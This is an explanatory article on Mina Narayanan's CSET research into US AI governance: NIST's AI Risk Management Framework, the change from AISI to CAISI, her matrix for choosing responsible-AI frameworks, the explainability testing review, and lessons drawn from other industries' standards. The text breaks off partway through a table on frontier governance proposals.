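# Mina Narayanan on AI Standards, Testing and US AI Governance

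## Narayanan's career and the institutions she writes about

Mina Narayanan is a senior research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. She studies how the United States governs artificial intelligence (AI). Most of her work concerns the standards AI products might have to meet, the tests meant to show whether those products work, and how organizations manage the risks of using them.

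According to her CSET biography, Narayanan has a bachelor's degree in software engineering from Auburn University, with a minor in political science, and a master's in public policy and management from Carnegie Mellon University. At the federal National Institute of Nursing Research, she analyzed research portfolios with topic modeling, a statistical method that groups documents by the words they share. She later worked in the State Department's Bureau of Consular Affairs, where she monitored international child abduction cases and prepared correspondence about them. Neither job was about AI policy, though the first resembles much of her later work, which involves sorting many documents by a fixed scheme. CSET still listed her as a research analyst in the summer of 2025, so her promotion is recent. Most of her publications have co-authors, and the views in them are the co-authors' as well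 as hers.

### CSET and its funders

CSET opened in early 2019 as part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service and grew from two people to 63 full-time staff by 2023, according to its annual report (CSET, 2023). Narayanan works in Assessment, one of its five lines of research. The other four cover national security uses of AI, economic competitiveness, the workforce, and the technology programs of countries such as China. CSET's *Assessment* page opens with the premise that AI systems are "failure-prone, unreliable, and opaque". The resulting research covers standards, testing procedures, auditing, certification and regulation, as well as accidents and how to prevent them.

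The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has supplied most of CSET's money. In January 2019 it recommended a grant of $55 million over five years, which its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* grant record lists under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". In 2021 it added $42 million, which CSET said took the center's total funding for 2019 to 2025 past $100 million. CSET's *Funding Policy* page lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor in its top bracket, above $10 million.

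Companies with a stake in AI rules appear lower on CSET's donor list. Google.org and the Musk Foundation each gave between $1 million and $10 million, while Microsoft, Apple, Scale AI and Nvidia gave much less. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier AI (systems at or slightly beyond the current cutting edge), also donated. CSET requires its staff to disclose outside interests to their managers, reviews those disclosures twice a year and whenever a project starts, and can take people off projects. It draws its research agenda from policymakers' questions and its staff's ideas. The list can show only who might have had influence, and nothing in it suggests that a donor shaped Narayanan's work.

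CSET also says it does not advocate for policies, though it allows its researchers to assess which actions would promote security. In practice the difference between the two is small, as Narayanan's 2023 report on standards makes eleven recommendations to Congress, several federal agencies and the standards bodies.

### Standards, conformity assessment and assurance

A standard is an agreed rule, guideline or measure for a product or process, and may be voluntary or legally binding. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) also separates documentary standards, which set out an approved way of carrying out a technical process, from measurement standards, which fix a unit such as the kilogram. Conformity assessment means showing that a product or process meets stated requirements through testing, inspection, audit, certification or accreditation. Accreditors check the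 people who carry out the other kinds of assessment.

Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED), for example, is a green building standard widely used in North America. It sets requirements for water use, the carbon that building materials release over their lifetime, and bicycle parking. Checking a building against these requirements is conformity assessment. A tenant can then rely on the resulting certificate without inspecting the building. The certificate provides assurance, which is evidence from tests, audits or documents that gives others grounds to trust a system.

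AI had little of this in 2023, and Narayanan and her co-authors gave two reasons. People do not agree on what AI is, which makes it hard to settle on measures that everyone accepts. The technology also changes quickly, so a standard written around one type of system may soon be obsolete, and its uses vary so much that the same rule would have to make sense for both an online shop and a weapon.

The disagreement over definitions continues. In March 2026, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a slide presentation by NIST, the US standards agency, set out four official definitions that differ in ways that could matter. A 2020 US law and the international standard both refer to objectives that humans define, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development includes systems that pursue "implicit" objectives. A joint committee of two international standards bodies has still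 published dozens of AI standards, so the lack of an agreed definition has slowed the work but not blocked it.

The same presentation also shows that some of the science does not exist yet, an obstacle that fits neither of the two reasons neatly. NIST sorts possible topics by how ready they are for standards. It considers terminology and testing methods urgent and ready. Conformity assessment and test datasets need more scientific work first, and explainability (whether people can understand why a system produced its output) needs "significant foundational work".

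On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The lawyer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The order affected pages such as NIST's overview of its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency edited the next day. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

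### What NIST can do, and the AI RMF

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It can research how to measure AI systems, run tests, publish guidance, send experts to standards bodies and coordinate the federal government's participation in them. It is not a regulator, and it cannot make companies follow its guidance or fine those that do not.

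NIST also cannot issue an international standard by itself. The International Organization for Standardization uses the word "standard" only for a document that a recognized body has approved by consensus, and government agencies are one of many groups that take part in the American system. NIST is trying to speed up the process within these limits. In a pilot called Zero Drafts, it picks a topic, writes a text with public comment, and hands the draft to a standards body, which decides what to do with it.

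NIST's best-known AI guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF. Congress asked for it in a 2020 law. NIST released it on January 26, 2023, after 18 months of work and about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations. It is voluntary and applies to any sector. It treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad the consequences would be, and it organizes the handling of risk into four functions, which the law firm Jones Day (2023) describes in plain terms:

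- Govern: set up the structures, teams and processes that keep an organization attentive to risk.
- Map: identify the risks and the wider circumstances that contribute to them.
- Measure: analyze, benchmark and monitor those risks.
- Manage: regularly assign resources to the risks that the organization has mapped and measured.

Suppose a bank wants software to screen loan applications. Under "govern", it decides who is responsible for the system and who may switch it off. Under "map", it works out whom a mistake could harm, including applicants who never use the software themselves. Under "measure", it tests how often the system errs and for whom, and keeps testing after launch. Under "manage", it ranks the problems and assigns staff and money to the worst, or abandons the project. "Govern" continues throughout the other three.

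NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) explicitly does not prescribe risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organization is ready to bear, so a bank cannot learn from it how many errors are too many. Two banks could follow every step, find the same error rate and make opposite decisions, and both would have used the framework properly. NIST also acknowledges that experts lack consensus on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk. The framework's "measure" function therefore relies on methods that the field has not settled, and much of Narayanan's research is about that problem.

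NIST adapts the framework to particular settings through documents called profiles. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026. NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

### The 2023 executive order, and how AISI became CAISI

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence. It had more than 100 provisions, on subjects including the security of AI systems, workers' rights, consumer protection, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Executive orders work mainly by giving tasks to federal agencies. On November 1, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies are run, followed with a draft policy that would create AI leadership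 posts across government and require specific safeguards wherever an agency's AI could affect people's rights or safety.

Narayanan and her colleagues had done most of the work for *Repurposing the Wheel* before the order came out. They published it in November 2023, called their recommendations consistent with the order, and offered them as detail for carrying it out. They asked that the coming federal guidance require agencies to look for risks from the links between their AI systems and other entities. In February 2024, CSET's Assessment team and one other CSET team sent NIST further recommendations after the agency asked for input related to the order.

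The Biden administration also created the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, the institute was set up within NIST in 2023. Its job was to understand the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them. NIST held the institute's first public workshop that November, and more than 280 organizations later formed a consortium associated with it.

Advice that relies on an executive order can lose its basis when a new president takes office. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On January 23 he signed his own, which gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). The White House released the plan on July 23, 2025, and the House Science Committee (2026) lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

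Some of Narayanan's early advice no longer applies. Her recommendation about the wording of a Biden-era policy became moot once the order behind that policy was gone, but her group's advice that agencies retest AI systems as they change is relevant under any president. NIST, to which she and her co-authors had addressed some of their proposals, has more to do since the change of administration. It leads 31 of the more than 90 federal actions in the action plan. One is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF, an instruction that NIST notes on its own copy of the framework.

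On June 3, 2025, before the plan came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) makes CAISI industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome. It stayed inside NIST, and its 2026 work includes testing frontier models before release.

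Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the move as another sign that the administration puts innovation first. The federal technology outlet FedScoop stressed that the institute had kept its core responsibilities. Oduro (2025), a policy manager, saw a loss in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, because AISI was meant to work with academics and civil society as well as companies, and because bias and discrimination were no longer on the agenda.

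These readings are compatible. Testing of dangerous capabilities continued, while the range of harms studied and the range of people with a say both narrowed. Oduro's account suggests that the narrowing began under Biden. She attended the 2023 workshop where NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, and she reports that the group became one on safety and security before he left office.

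### Her main publications

In order of date, with the method of each:

- 2023: a matrix to help organizations choose among process frameworks, which are qualitative guides to the steps for building or using AI responsibly, as opposed to technical tools. The method is a review of published documents.
- November 2023: *Repurposing the Wheel*, with Alexandra Seymour, Heather Frase and Karson Elmgren. It uses case studies of five other fields, which a working group discussed between July and October 2022.
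- February 2025: *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, which CSET credits to Narayanan, Christian Schoeberl and Tim G. J. Rudner. They reviewed how researchers back up claims that AI recommendation systems are explainable.
- July and October 2025: a two-part analysis, listed on her CSET page, of 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. It draws on AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents.
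- November 2025: *AI Governance at the Frontier*, with Jessica Ji, Vikram Venkatram and Ngor Luong. They took apart five proposals for governing AI to find the assumptions underneath.

Her commentary includes joint op-eds in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *The Hill*, *The National Interest* and *Newsweek*, and a March 2026 analysis, with Ji and Venkatram, of the White House's proposed national AI policy. Her solo commentary is mostly in interviews. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) records that she commented in TechCrunch in July 2026 on how the government clears frontier models for release.

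## Reviews of AI frameworks and of explainability tests

By 2023, an organization that wanted to use AI responsibly had dozens of free guides to choose from and could have trouble picking one. Narayanan and Schoeberl (2023) tried to make the choice easier in *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks*, which collects process frameworks like NIST's AI RMF and sorts them by who would use them and for what.

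Process frameworks are appealing because they fit almost any organization. A technical tool may work with only one type of model, while written steps for assessing a system's impact can suit both a small team working on image recognition and a company with a whole division for testing language models. The drawback of this generality is that many frameworks name no audience, and others name one as broad as "AI practitioners". A large company can pay someone to work out who should do what, but the authors worry that a small one will give up.

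### How the matrix works

The matrix sorts frameworks first by user, meaning the people who carry out a framework's steps. They are usually not the people who use the finished AI system.

Development and production teams include engineers, data scientists, product managers and specialists who know the setting in which the system will run. One framework for these teams recommends boundary value analysis, in which someone who works closely with the software tests it with inputs at the very edge of the permitted range. Governance teams consist mostly of executives and owners, who handle oversight and compliance. A framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) suits these teams because it recommends assessing how an AI system affects human rights and democratic values.

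The other dimension is utility, meaning what a framework is useful for. Some frameworks deal with components, the parts of an AI system such as its data or model. Model Cards, for example, are short documents that record where a trained model came from, what data it relies on and which uses it suits. Other frameworks follow a system's lifecycle from design to retirement. Reviewable Automated Decision-Making has separate stages for commissioning a system, building it, using it to make decisions and investigating it afterward. The last category, characteristics, covers frameworks organized around properties such as fairness or privacy.

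A framework about components is of little use to an executive who wants to know how an AI product is doing in the market. A lifecycle framework helps a manager work out when a risk might arise and who should deal with it, but it is less useful for matters that don't belong to a particular stage, such as a culture of safety. Frameworks about characteristics connect daily work to an organization's goals, provided the organization takes those goals seriously. Narayanan and Schoeberl warn that organizations can also easily use these frameworks for ethics washing, professing values without acting on them.

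A framework can belong to more than one category. That gives seven possible combinations for each type of user, and 14 cells in all. The authors describe their collection variously as about 40 frameworks and more than 40, but their tables list 45:

| Category | Development and production teams | Governance teams |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics only | 5 | 9 |
| Components only | 4 | 0 |
| Lifecycle only | 0 | 7 |
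| Components and lifecycle | 3 | 5 |
| Components and characteristics | 2 | 4 |
| Lifecycle and characteristics | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 31 |

In one of the report's examples, a data scientist has to document the datasets behind a machine learning model. People close to a model usually do that job, so she looks at the frameworks for development teams. Data is a component, and the design phase, which she cares most about, is part of the lifecycle, so she goes to the cell that combines the two. It contains three frameworks. One is about testing groups of autonomous agents, which doesn't help her. The other two are *Datasheets for Datasets* and *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*.

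Narayanan and Schoeberl suggest that she might pick *Datasheets for Datasets*. It covers why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and labeled it, how they will distribute it and who will maintain it. An appendix to the report shows that most of its stages match those of *Towards Accountability*. Only *Towards Accountability* has a stage for testing a dataset, and Narayanan and Schoeberl recommend it if she needs help with that. It has no stage for distributing a dataset, though, and they suggest combining the two frameworks if she is building a whole data pipeline.

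In this case the matrix cuts 45 candidates to three, which are easy to compare. It helps less in the report's second example, an executive at a marketing company who wants ethical practices throughout the organization. His search ends in the cell for governance and characteristics, which holds nine frameworks. The report says he may pick Salesforce's AI Ethics Maturity Model but doesn't explain why he should prefer it to the other eight. The third example is a lawyer who belongs to neither type of team and has to draw on both rows.

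### What the matrix can and cannot show

The search for frameworks started from three well-known ones for documenting AI: *Datasheets for Datasets*, Model Cards and FactSheets. It then covered the works that these three cite, the 50 most-cited works on Google Scholar that cite them, mentions of the word "framework" in eight AI newsletters from January 2021 to June 2022, and suggestions from colleagues. To qualify, a framework had to be free and openly available, and its main purpose had to be helping an organization put responsible AI into practice through definite steps.

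The matrix excludes bare lists of principles, technical tools, regulations and advice on buying AI from others. It also excludes standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), because many of these were behind a paywall or still in development. Excluding them is sensible for a free guide, but a company that wants its AI system certified against a formal standard will not find that standard in the matrix. The matrix also won't help much with generative AI, because the newsletter search stopped five months before ChatGPT came out.

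The matrix does show how the guidance in this sample is distributed. Of the 45 frameworks, 26 cover characteristics, and 14 of those cover nothing else. Only four cover components alone, and seven cover the lifecycle alone. Narayanan and Schoeberl suspect that characteristics are popular because an organization can easily endorse them without acting on them, though they have no direct evidence of this motive. They also offer the more innocent explanation that properties such as accountability dominate public discussion of responsible AI. They advise anyone writing a new framework to consider components or the lifecycle instead of characteristics.

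The count of 14 development frameworks out of 45 understates how much guidance developers have, because most of the governance frameworks also contain steps for them. The development frameworks contain no steps for managers, so documents with something for both groups tend to appear in the governance total.

The review offers two plausible explanations for the empty cells. It suggests that no governance framework deals only with components because executives lack the technical knowledge to take a system apart, and that purely lifecycle frameworks fall to governance teams because managers may have to approve each stage. However, 45 documents spread over 14 cells average only about three per cell, so a slightly different search could have filled a gap.

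Sorting the frameworks also took judgment. The authors classify the AI RMF as a lifecycle framework but acknowledge that its functions do not belong to particular stages. Their methods appendix explains how they found the frameworks but not how they settled cases like this one, so other readers might have filled in the table differently.

The report also contains no evidence that any of the frameworks works. Finding out would require comparing the AI systems of organizations that followed a framework with those of organizations that did not. The report doesn't test the matrix either. The data scientist, the executive and the lawyer are invented, and nobody has shown that real people choose better with the matrix than with an ordinary web search, so the matrix is best treated as a well-organized list of frameworks to read.

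For organizations that have already settled on the AI RMF, CSET's Assessment team has a separate template for writing their own profiles of it.

### How researchers test explanations

One of the governance frameworks in the matrix, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, covers explaining decisions made with AI. An organization could follow it fully and still not know whether anyone understood the explanations. Narayanan, Schoeberl and Tim G. J. Rudner examined this problem in *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, which CSET published in February 2025.

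The three authors reviewed research papers on recommendation systems, the software that suggests films, products, news articles or jobs. These systems often explain their suggestions, for example by noting that a film resembles one the viewer has just watched. They examined how researchers described explainability and a closely related term, interpretability, and how researchers supported their claims to have achieved either. They studied published papers partly because companies do not always disclose how they test their products.

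Researchers testing for explainability and interpretability described the two terms differently from paper to paper and did not clearly separate them. CSET's report sorts the descriptions into four kinds. Some rely on other principles, as when a researcher equates explainability with transparency. Some focus on how the system works internally. Others require a reason for each recommendation, and the rest name a result the explanation should produce, such as greater trust. A system could easily be explainable in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a recommender with a simple, visible structure may still give reasons that mean nothing to a shopper.

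The review identifies five approaches to evaluation: case studies, comparative evaluations, parameter tuning, surveys and operational evaluations. It also distinguishes system correctness, which is whether a system meets its designers' specification, from system effectiveness, which is whether it does what it should do for people in real use. According to CSET's summary, papers "strongly favor" tests of correctness.

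*Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations* (Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein, 2025) describes a recommender called Novel and Explainable Matrix Factorization. It treats an item as explainable to a user if a certain number of people with similar tastes have also interacted with that item. If too few have, it cannot offer an explanation. This definition is precise and easy to check, but it does not cover whether the user understands the explanation.

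Suppose a film service adopts this design, sets the number at five, and tells viewers that "five people with tastes like yours watched this". In a case study, its researchers confirm that the line under a film recommended to one viewer is true. In a comparative evaluation, they find that their system can explain more of its recommendations than an older one. They then tune a parameter by changing the five to three or ten and recording what happens. The results are good each time, so the system is correct.

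The researchers then survey viewers, who say the line does not help them judge whether they would enjoy the film. Finally, they run an operational evaluation, in which some viewers see the explanations for a month and others do not. Both groups abandon the same share of films halfway through. If the explanations were supposed to help people choose, the system is not effective, even though every line it displayed was accurate.

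The failure in this example is invented, but Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*, a news item for the AI auditing firm BABL AI, reports a real imbalance in testing among the papers that CSET reviewed. Case studies appeared in 88% of the papers, comparative evaluations in 63%, surveys in 19% and operational evaluations in 4%. The figures add up to more than 100% because many papers used several approaches. So in at least 77% of the papers, researchers claimed that a system was explainable without using a survey or an operational evaluation, the two approaches that put its explanations in front of people.

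### Do other researchers see the same split?

Wardatzky and colleagues noticed something similar while reading 1,012 papers for a survey of explanations in recommendation systems. They divide explanation into four steps, in which the system works out the causes of a recommendation, produces a structured summary, puts the summary into a format such as a sentence or a chart, and communicates it to the user. Researchers who invent new methods mostly evaluate the first two steps, while those who study users mostly evaluate the last two, often with explanations they have written or simulated themselves.

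This position paper does not count the studies on each side, so it supports the direction of CSET's finding but not its size. It also complicates the finding, because a survey provides little evidence of how well any actual system explains itself if its participants judged explanations that no system had generated. Some of the 19% could have this weakness.

Tests of correctness can reasonably be defended because they are inexpensive and researchers can repeat them exactly, whereas user studies are slow and cannot cover all the formats in which a system can present the same explanation. An older classification by the computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim, which Wardatzky and colleagues discuss, accepts formal measures of quality as stand-ins for human judgment if they reflect how explanations perform in real use. Someone has to check that they do, and for recommendation systems, Wardatzky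 and colleagues consider the existing stand-ins insufficient. Some researchers, for example, score an explanation by its similarity to users' reviews, although people tend to write reviews when they loved or hated something.

User studies can also go wrong. Asking people how much an explanation improved their understanding may give a different result from testing their understanding before and after. Most participants come from rich Western countries, even when the product is for a much wider public. More surveys would therefore help only if researchers designed them well.

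### How far the finding reaches

Narayanan and her co-authors say that further work must establish whether their results hold in other areas of research. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) suggests that testing with people is also uncommon across explainable AI. Suh and colleagues found that 0.7% of 18,254 papers offered evidence from such tests, whereas 19% of the recommender papers included surveys. The two figures are hard to compare because the CSET review covers papers that focus on explainability in one kind of product, while the larger collection spans the whole field and probably includes many papers that never claimed to help a human user.

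The other limit is that the review covers published research and does not establish how much that research influences developers. Commercial practice may differ. A streaming service with millions of users can easily show an explanation to half of them and compare the results, which few academics can do. It may therefore run many more operational evaluations than the 4% figure suggests. But clicks and viewing time are the easiest results for it to measure, and a persuasive explanation could raise both without helping users understand why they saw the recommendation.

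Narayanan and her coauthors recommend that policymakers invest in standards for evaluating AI safety and in people who can judge the quality of evaluations. If a law required recommendation systems to be explainable, a company could submit a few well-chosen case studies and claim to have complied. The claim might well succeed unless the law specified what kind of evidence was required and the regulator employed someone who could tell a test of correctness from a test of effectiveness.

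That argument is sound for explainability, but extending it to AI safety in general goes well beyond a review of recommender papers. The disagreement over definitions in the CSET review supports NIST's view that explainability is not yet ready for a standard. A detailed standard written now could lock in a poor measure. A more modest one might still be useful. It could require developers to state whether they had tested a system against its specification or with its intended users, without having to settle how best to measure understanding.

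A year earlier, in March 2024, Narayanan had talked about standards as a guest on the podcast *AI, Government, and the Future*. The episode, *Assessing Risks and Setting Effective AI Standards with Mina Narayanan* (2024), covered the need for standards and testing to deal with bias and other risks. She and the host also discussed industry's role, funding, and coordination between the branches of government.

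## Case studies of other industries' standards and of AI governance proposals

Four months before that interview, Narayanan and colleagues published *Repurposing the Wheel*, which looks for lessons in fields with well-established standards. It grew out of a working group that CSET ran with another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The group met five times in 2022 and studied banking, worker safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices. Invited speakers explained how people in each field write standards and get others to follow them. The participants came from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments, and most had experience with AI. At the last session, the participants identified common themes, which were the basis for the paper's six takeaways and 11 recommendations.

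### Banks and shared dependence

The first takeaway is that one organization's failure can damage many others. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks cooperate, judges how critical a bank is by its size, cross-border activity, connections, and complexity, and by how easily others could replace it. The results inform rules that require critical banks to be able to absorb larger losses.

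AI systems can depend on each other in a similar way. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 supported a shopping assistant from Instacart, a business product called EinsteinGPT and Snapchat's chatbot, so a flaw in GPT-4 could have affected users of all three. The authors recommend that operators of critical infrastructure develop their own indicators, such as whether a substitute for an AI system exists. They also want federal agencies to decide in advance what would make them override, recall or shut down a system.

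The comparison with banks is more useful for finding dependence than for dealing with it. A critical bank can hold more capital, which covers losses from almost any cause, but AI has no equivalent buffer. A hospital whose AI supplier fails needs a second supplier or a manual procedure, and the second supplier won't help if it relies on the same underlying model.

One international standard sets a permitted range for large banks' debt. The speaker at the banking session said that banks typically choose the maximum, despite the higher risk, because it is the most profitable. AI developers would face a similar temptation if a standard let them choose how long to test a model.

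### Medical devices and predicate creep

The second takeaway is that testing should be stricter for riskier systems and should continue as they change. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Those in the highest class, such as pacemakers, always need testing. Some lower-risk devices can take a shortcut if they are "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and its technological characteristics must either be the same or raise no new concerns about safety or effectiveness.

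A manufacturer can change a device many times without a new approval, as long as each change is minor. Eventually the device may be very different from the one the FDA reviewed, a problem called predicate creep.

Suppose an AI tool misses 5% of tumors when a regulator tests it. The developer may release an update without a new test if the miss rate rises by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. The developer releases ten updates that each raise the miss rate by 0.8 points. None of them requires a new test, and the tool now misses 13% of tumors. If the rule had compared each version with the last one the regulator tested, the second update would have required a new test, because the total increase had reached 1.6 points.

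Real cases are harder to catch than this because several seemingly harmless changes can interact and create a risk that nobody measures. Speakers at the workshop mentioned a proposal to exclude predicate devices more than ten years old. But older devices tend to be simpler and better understood, so the FDA could lose some of its best points of comparison.

The paper acknowledges that substantial equivalence fits AI poorly. Engineers can usually trace a medical device's risks to known features, such as an electric current above a certain threshold. They cannot do this reliably for AI because researchers have a limited understanding of how changes to a model's size or training data affect its behavior. Developers also keep adjusting models after release, and two systems that were alike at launch may behave differently in different settings. The FDA's experience is therefore more useful to AI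 regulators as a warning about small changes than as a shortcut to copy.

The authors recommend that agencies specify which changes to a system or its surroundings require a new test, hold human reviews at least once a year, and share their procedures. For the Defense Department, they recommend thresholds designed for AI. The rigor of testing there depends partly on what a system costs. For example, programs worth at least $3.065 billion get more thorough tests. But a cheap AI system that misclassifies what it sees could still do serious harm.

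### Help without punishment

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for worker safety, separates assistance from enforcement. Some staff explain the rules and run seminars, while others inspect workplaces, usually without notice, and can issue fines. Smaller businesses can ask for a free visit from a state consultant, who does not report violations to the enforcement staff. Inspections stop until the consultation case closes, and the business must correct its problems by then.

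AI rules could be expensive for small companies. A study for the European Union estimated that a small business without a quality management system would spend a couple hundred thousand euros on compliance for one high-risk AI product. Narayanan and her co-authors recommend that Congress create a pilot AI Compliance Assistance Office in the Commerce Department, separate from any enforcement.

OSHA can offer businesses a break from inspections because it conducts them. Congress had passed no AI regulations in 2023, so a new office could have given companies advice but would have had no inspections to spare them. The authors knew this and wanted the office to hire experts and get to know companies before any rules existed. Their evidence that OSHA's approach works is fairly limited. They report that its assistance staff carried out more than 6,200 outreach activities in fiscal year 2022, affecting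 2.7 million people, but don't say how many injuries these prevented.

### Public lists of offenders

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Three times a year it names countries that enforce these standards weakly. Countries on its grey list face closer monitoring while they fix the problems. FATF calls on its members to apply extra checks, and sometimes countermeasures, to countries on its black list. By FATF's count, 72 of the 98 countries it had listed had made reforms and come off the lists.

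The authors conclude that the lists work and recommend that the United States propose an equivalent for AI in the G7 group of large economies. The AI grey list would name companies and countries with questionable conduct, and the black list would name those that have a record of unsafe behavior and resist changing it.

The FATF figure is encouraging but does not show how much the lists achieved. Some of the 72 countries might have reformed anyway, and FATF itself decides when a country has done enough. The figure is even weaker evidence that a list would work on companies. Black-listing puts pressure on a country partly because the extra checks make it harder to do business abroad. A black-listed AI company would suffer mainly if its customers cared, and many might not if the product was cheap and good. FATF also judges countries against an agreed standard, which AI lacks. A list of AI companies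 would probably have more effect if governments refused to buy from the companies on it.

### Outside organizations and checks on the standards themselves

The fourth takeaway concerns outside organizations. If nobody accredits the certifiers, companies can choose the most lenient one, so the paper recommends that the White House budget office commission a study of accreditation for AI. It also calls on professional associations to help small firms pay for standards, to protect whistleblowers and to collect anonymous reports of AI risks. The fifth takeaway, which includes the FATF proposal, suggests that NIST open an online portal for reporting technical advances between revisions of the AI RMF. NIST's cybersecurity framework took four years to update, which the paper describes as too slow for AI.

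The sixth takeaway is that standards bodies should coordinate with each other and regularly check whether their standards work. Many companies may adopt a standard that is too lenient to bring real improvement, while few may adopt one that is too strict. Harms that a standard might have prevented can also occur while it is being developed, and OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010. Consulting more people makes a standard more robust but slower to produce. The paper calls for a balance but does not specify one.

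Their own discussion of LEED, the green building standard, shows how hard it is to tell whether a standard works. They first cite research that found LEED buildings produced 50% less greenhouse gas from water use than conventional buildings, and 48% less from solid waste. They later cite research suggesting that the standard is less closely linked to environmental results than people had thought. Some of these buildings might have been efficient anyway, since saving resources also saves money.

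The paper recommends that standards bodies meet twice a year, and that NIST support testbeds where organizations can try out voluntary AI standards with expert help. Testbeds can show whether companies are able to comply, but they are less suited to showing whether compliance reduces harm. For that, the paper suggests starting with simple comparisons, such as how often different organizations have cybersecurity incidents. These comparisons would have the same problem as LEED, because the organizations that adopt standards may already be more careful.

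### How much the workshop can support

A workshop of invited speakers is a good way to learn how a system operates and where its practitioners see problems, but not to find out whether the system caused the results they describe. The organizers also chose fields with well-established standards, so the group heard little about industries that tried to write standards and gave up. The recommendations are best read as informed suggestions, and some, such as the advice on retesting, have stronger arguments than others.

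At least two of the report's proposals have counterparts in policy. The budget office's draft policy of November 2023 might have made regular retesting compulsory for some federal AI systems. The draft predates the report, so it is evidence of agreement, not influence. In September 2026, California passed laws creating a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). These laws resemble the report's proposal for overseeing certifiers, although the report called for a federal study, and the resemblance does not show that legislators used the report.

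### Do standards suit AI at all?

Legal and technology scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on standards. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) object to treating AI evaluations, such as benchmark tests, as standards. Standards require consensus, whereas a company can write an evaluation alone or pick from many the one that makes its product look best. Other industries use evaluations to check products against an agreed standard, but in AI the evaluations came first, and Abdu and Jacobs argue that they are now replacing standards.

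Abdu and Jacobs also warn that comparisons with older industries can delay regulation. Their example is Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said that the science of testing AI was much less developed than the science of testing airplanes and cars. They read this as an argument for postponing regulation, though in the passage they quote, Amodei asks only for research funding.

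Most of Abdu and Jacobs's criticism does not apply to *Repurposing the Wheel*, which is largely about how people agree on standards. Abdu and Jacobs also want proper standards, written before the evaluations. But their argument exposes a gap in the advice on retesting. An agency that retests a system every year without an agreed standard still has to choose a test, and it might choose the developer's own.

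Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, are much more optimistic. They argue that voluntary standards from private bodies are the best realistic way to govern AI, though not an ideal one. If a regulator mandates a poor technical specification, everyone has to follow it, whereas users can choose the better of competing standards. For instance, many people expected Bluetooth to become the main way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range.

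Mueller and Yoo concede that companies may have little commercial reason to adopt some standards, such as those against algorithmic bias. They expect existing law and fear of a public backlash to help, along with the threat of regulation if voluntary efforts fail. They also note a sharp rise in hostility to federal agencies under President Trump, which they treat as a reason to prefer a system that needs less government. But that hostility also gives companies reason to doubt that regulation is coming, which weakens the threat.

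The workshop's cases suggest that both sides are partly right. Real estate developers adopted LEED without any legal requirement, partly because efficient buildings save money. Banks that had a choice took the riskier and more profitable option. Voluntary AI standards will probably spread where they pay for themselves, while those that only add costs will likely spread only if a law or a large customer requires them.

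### The assumptions behind five proposals

Two years after the workshop report, Narayanan turned from other industries to proposals for governing AI. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) examined five American proposals by asking why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They left out when to govern because the proposals rarely specified the order of their measures.

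| Proposal | Source | Main concern | Some of its tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk (2023) | OpenAI | Catastrophic risks | Internal risk framework, outside testers |
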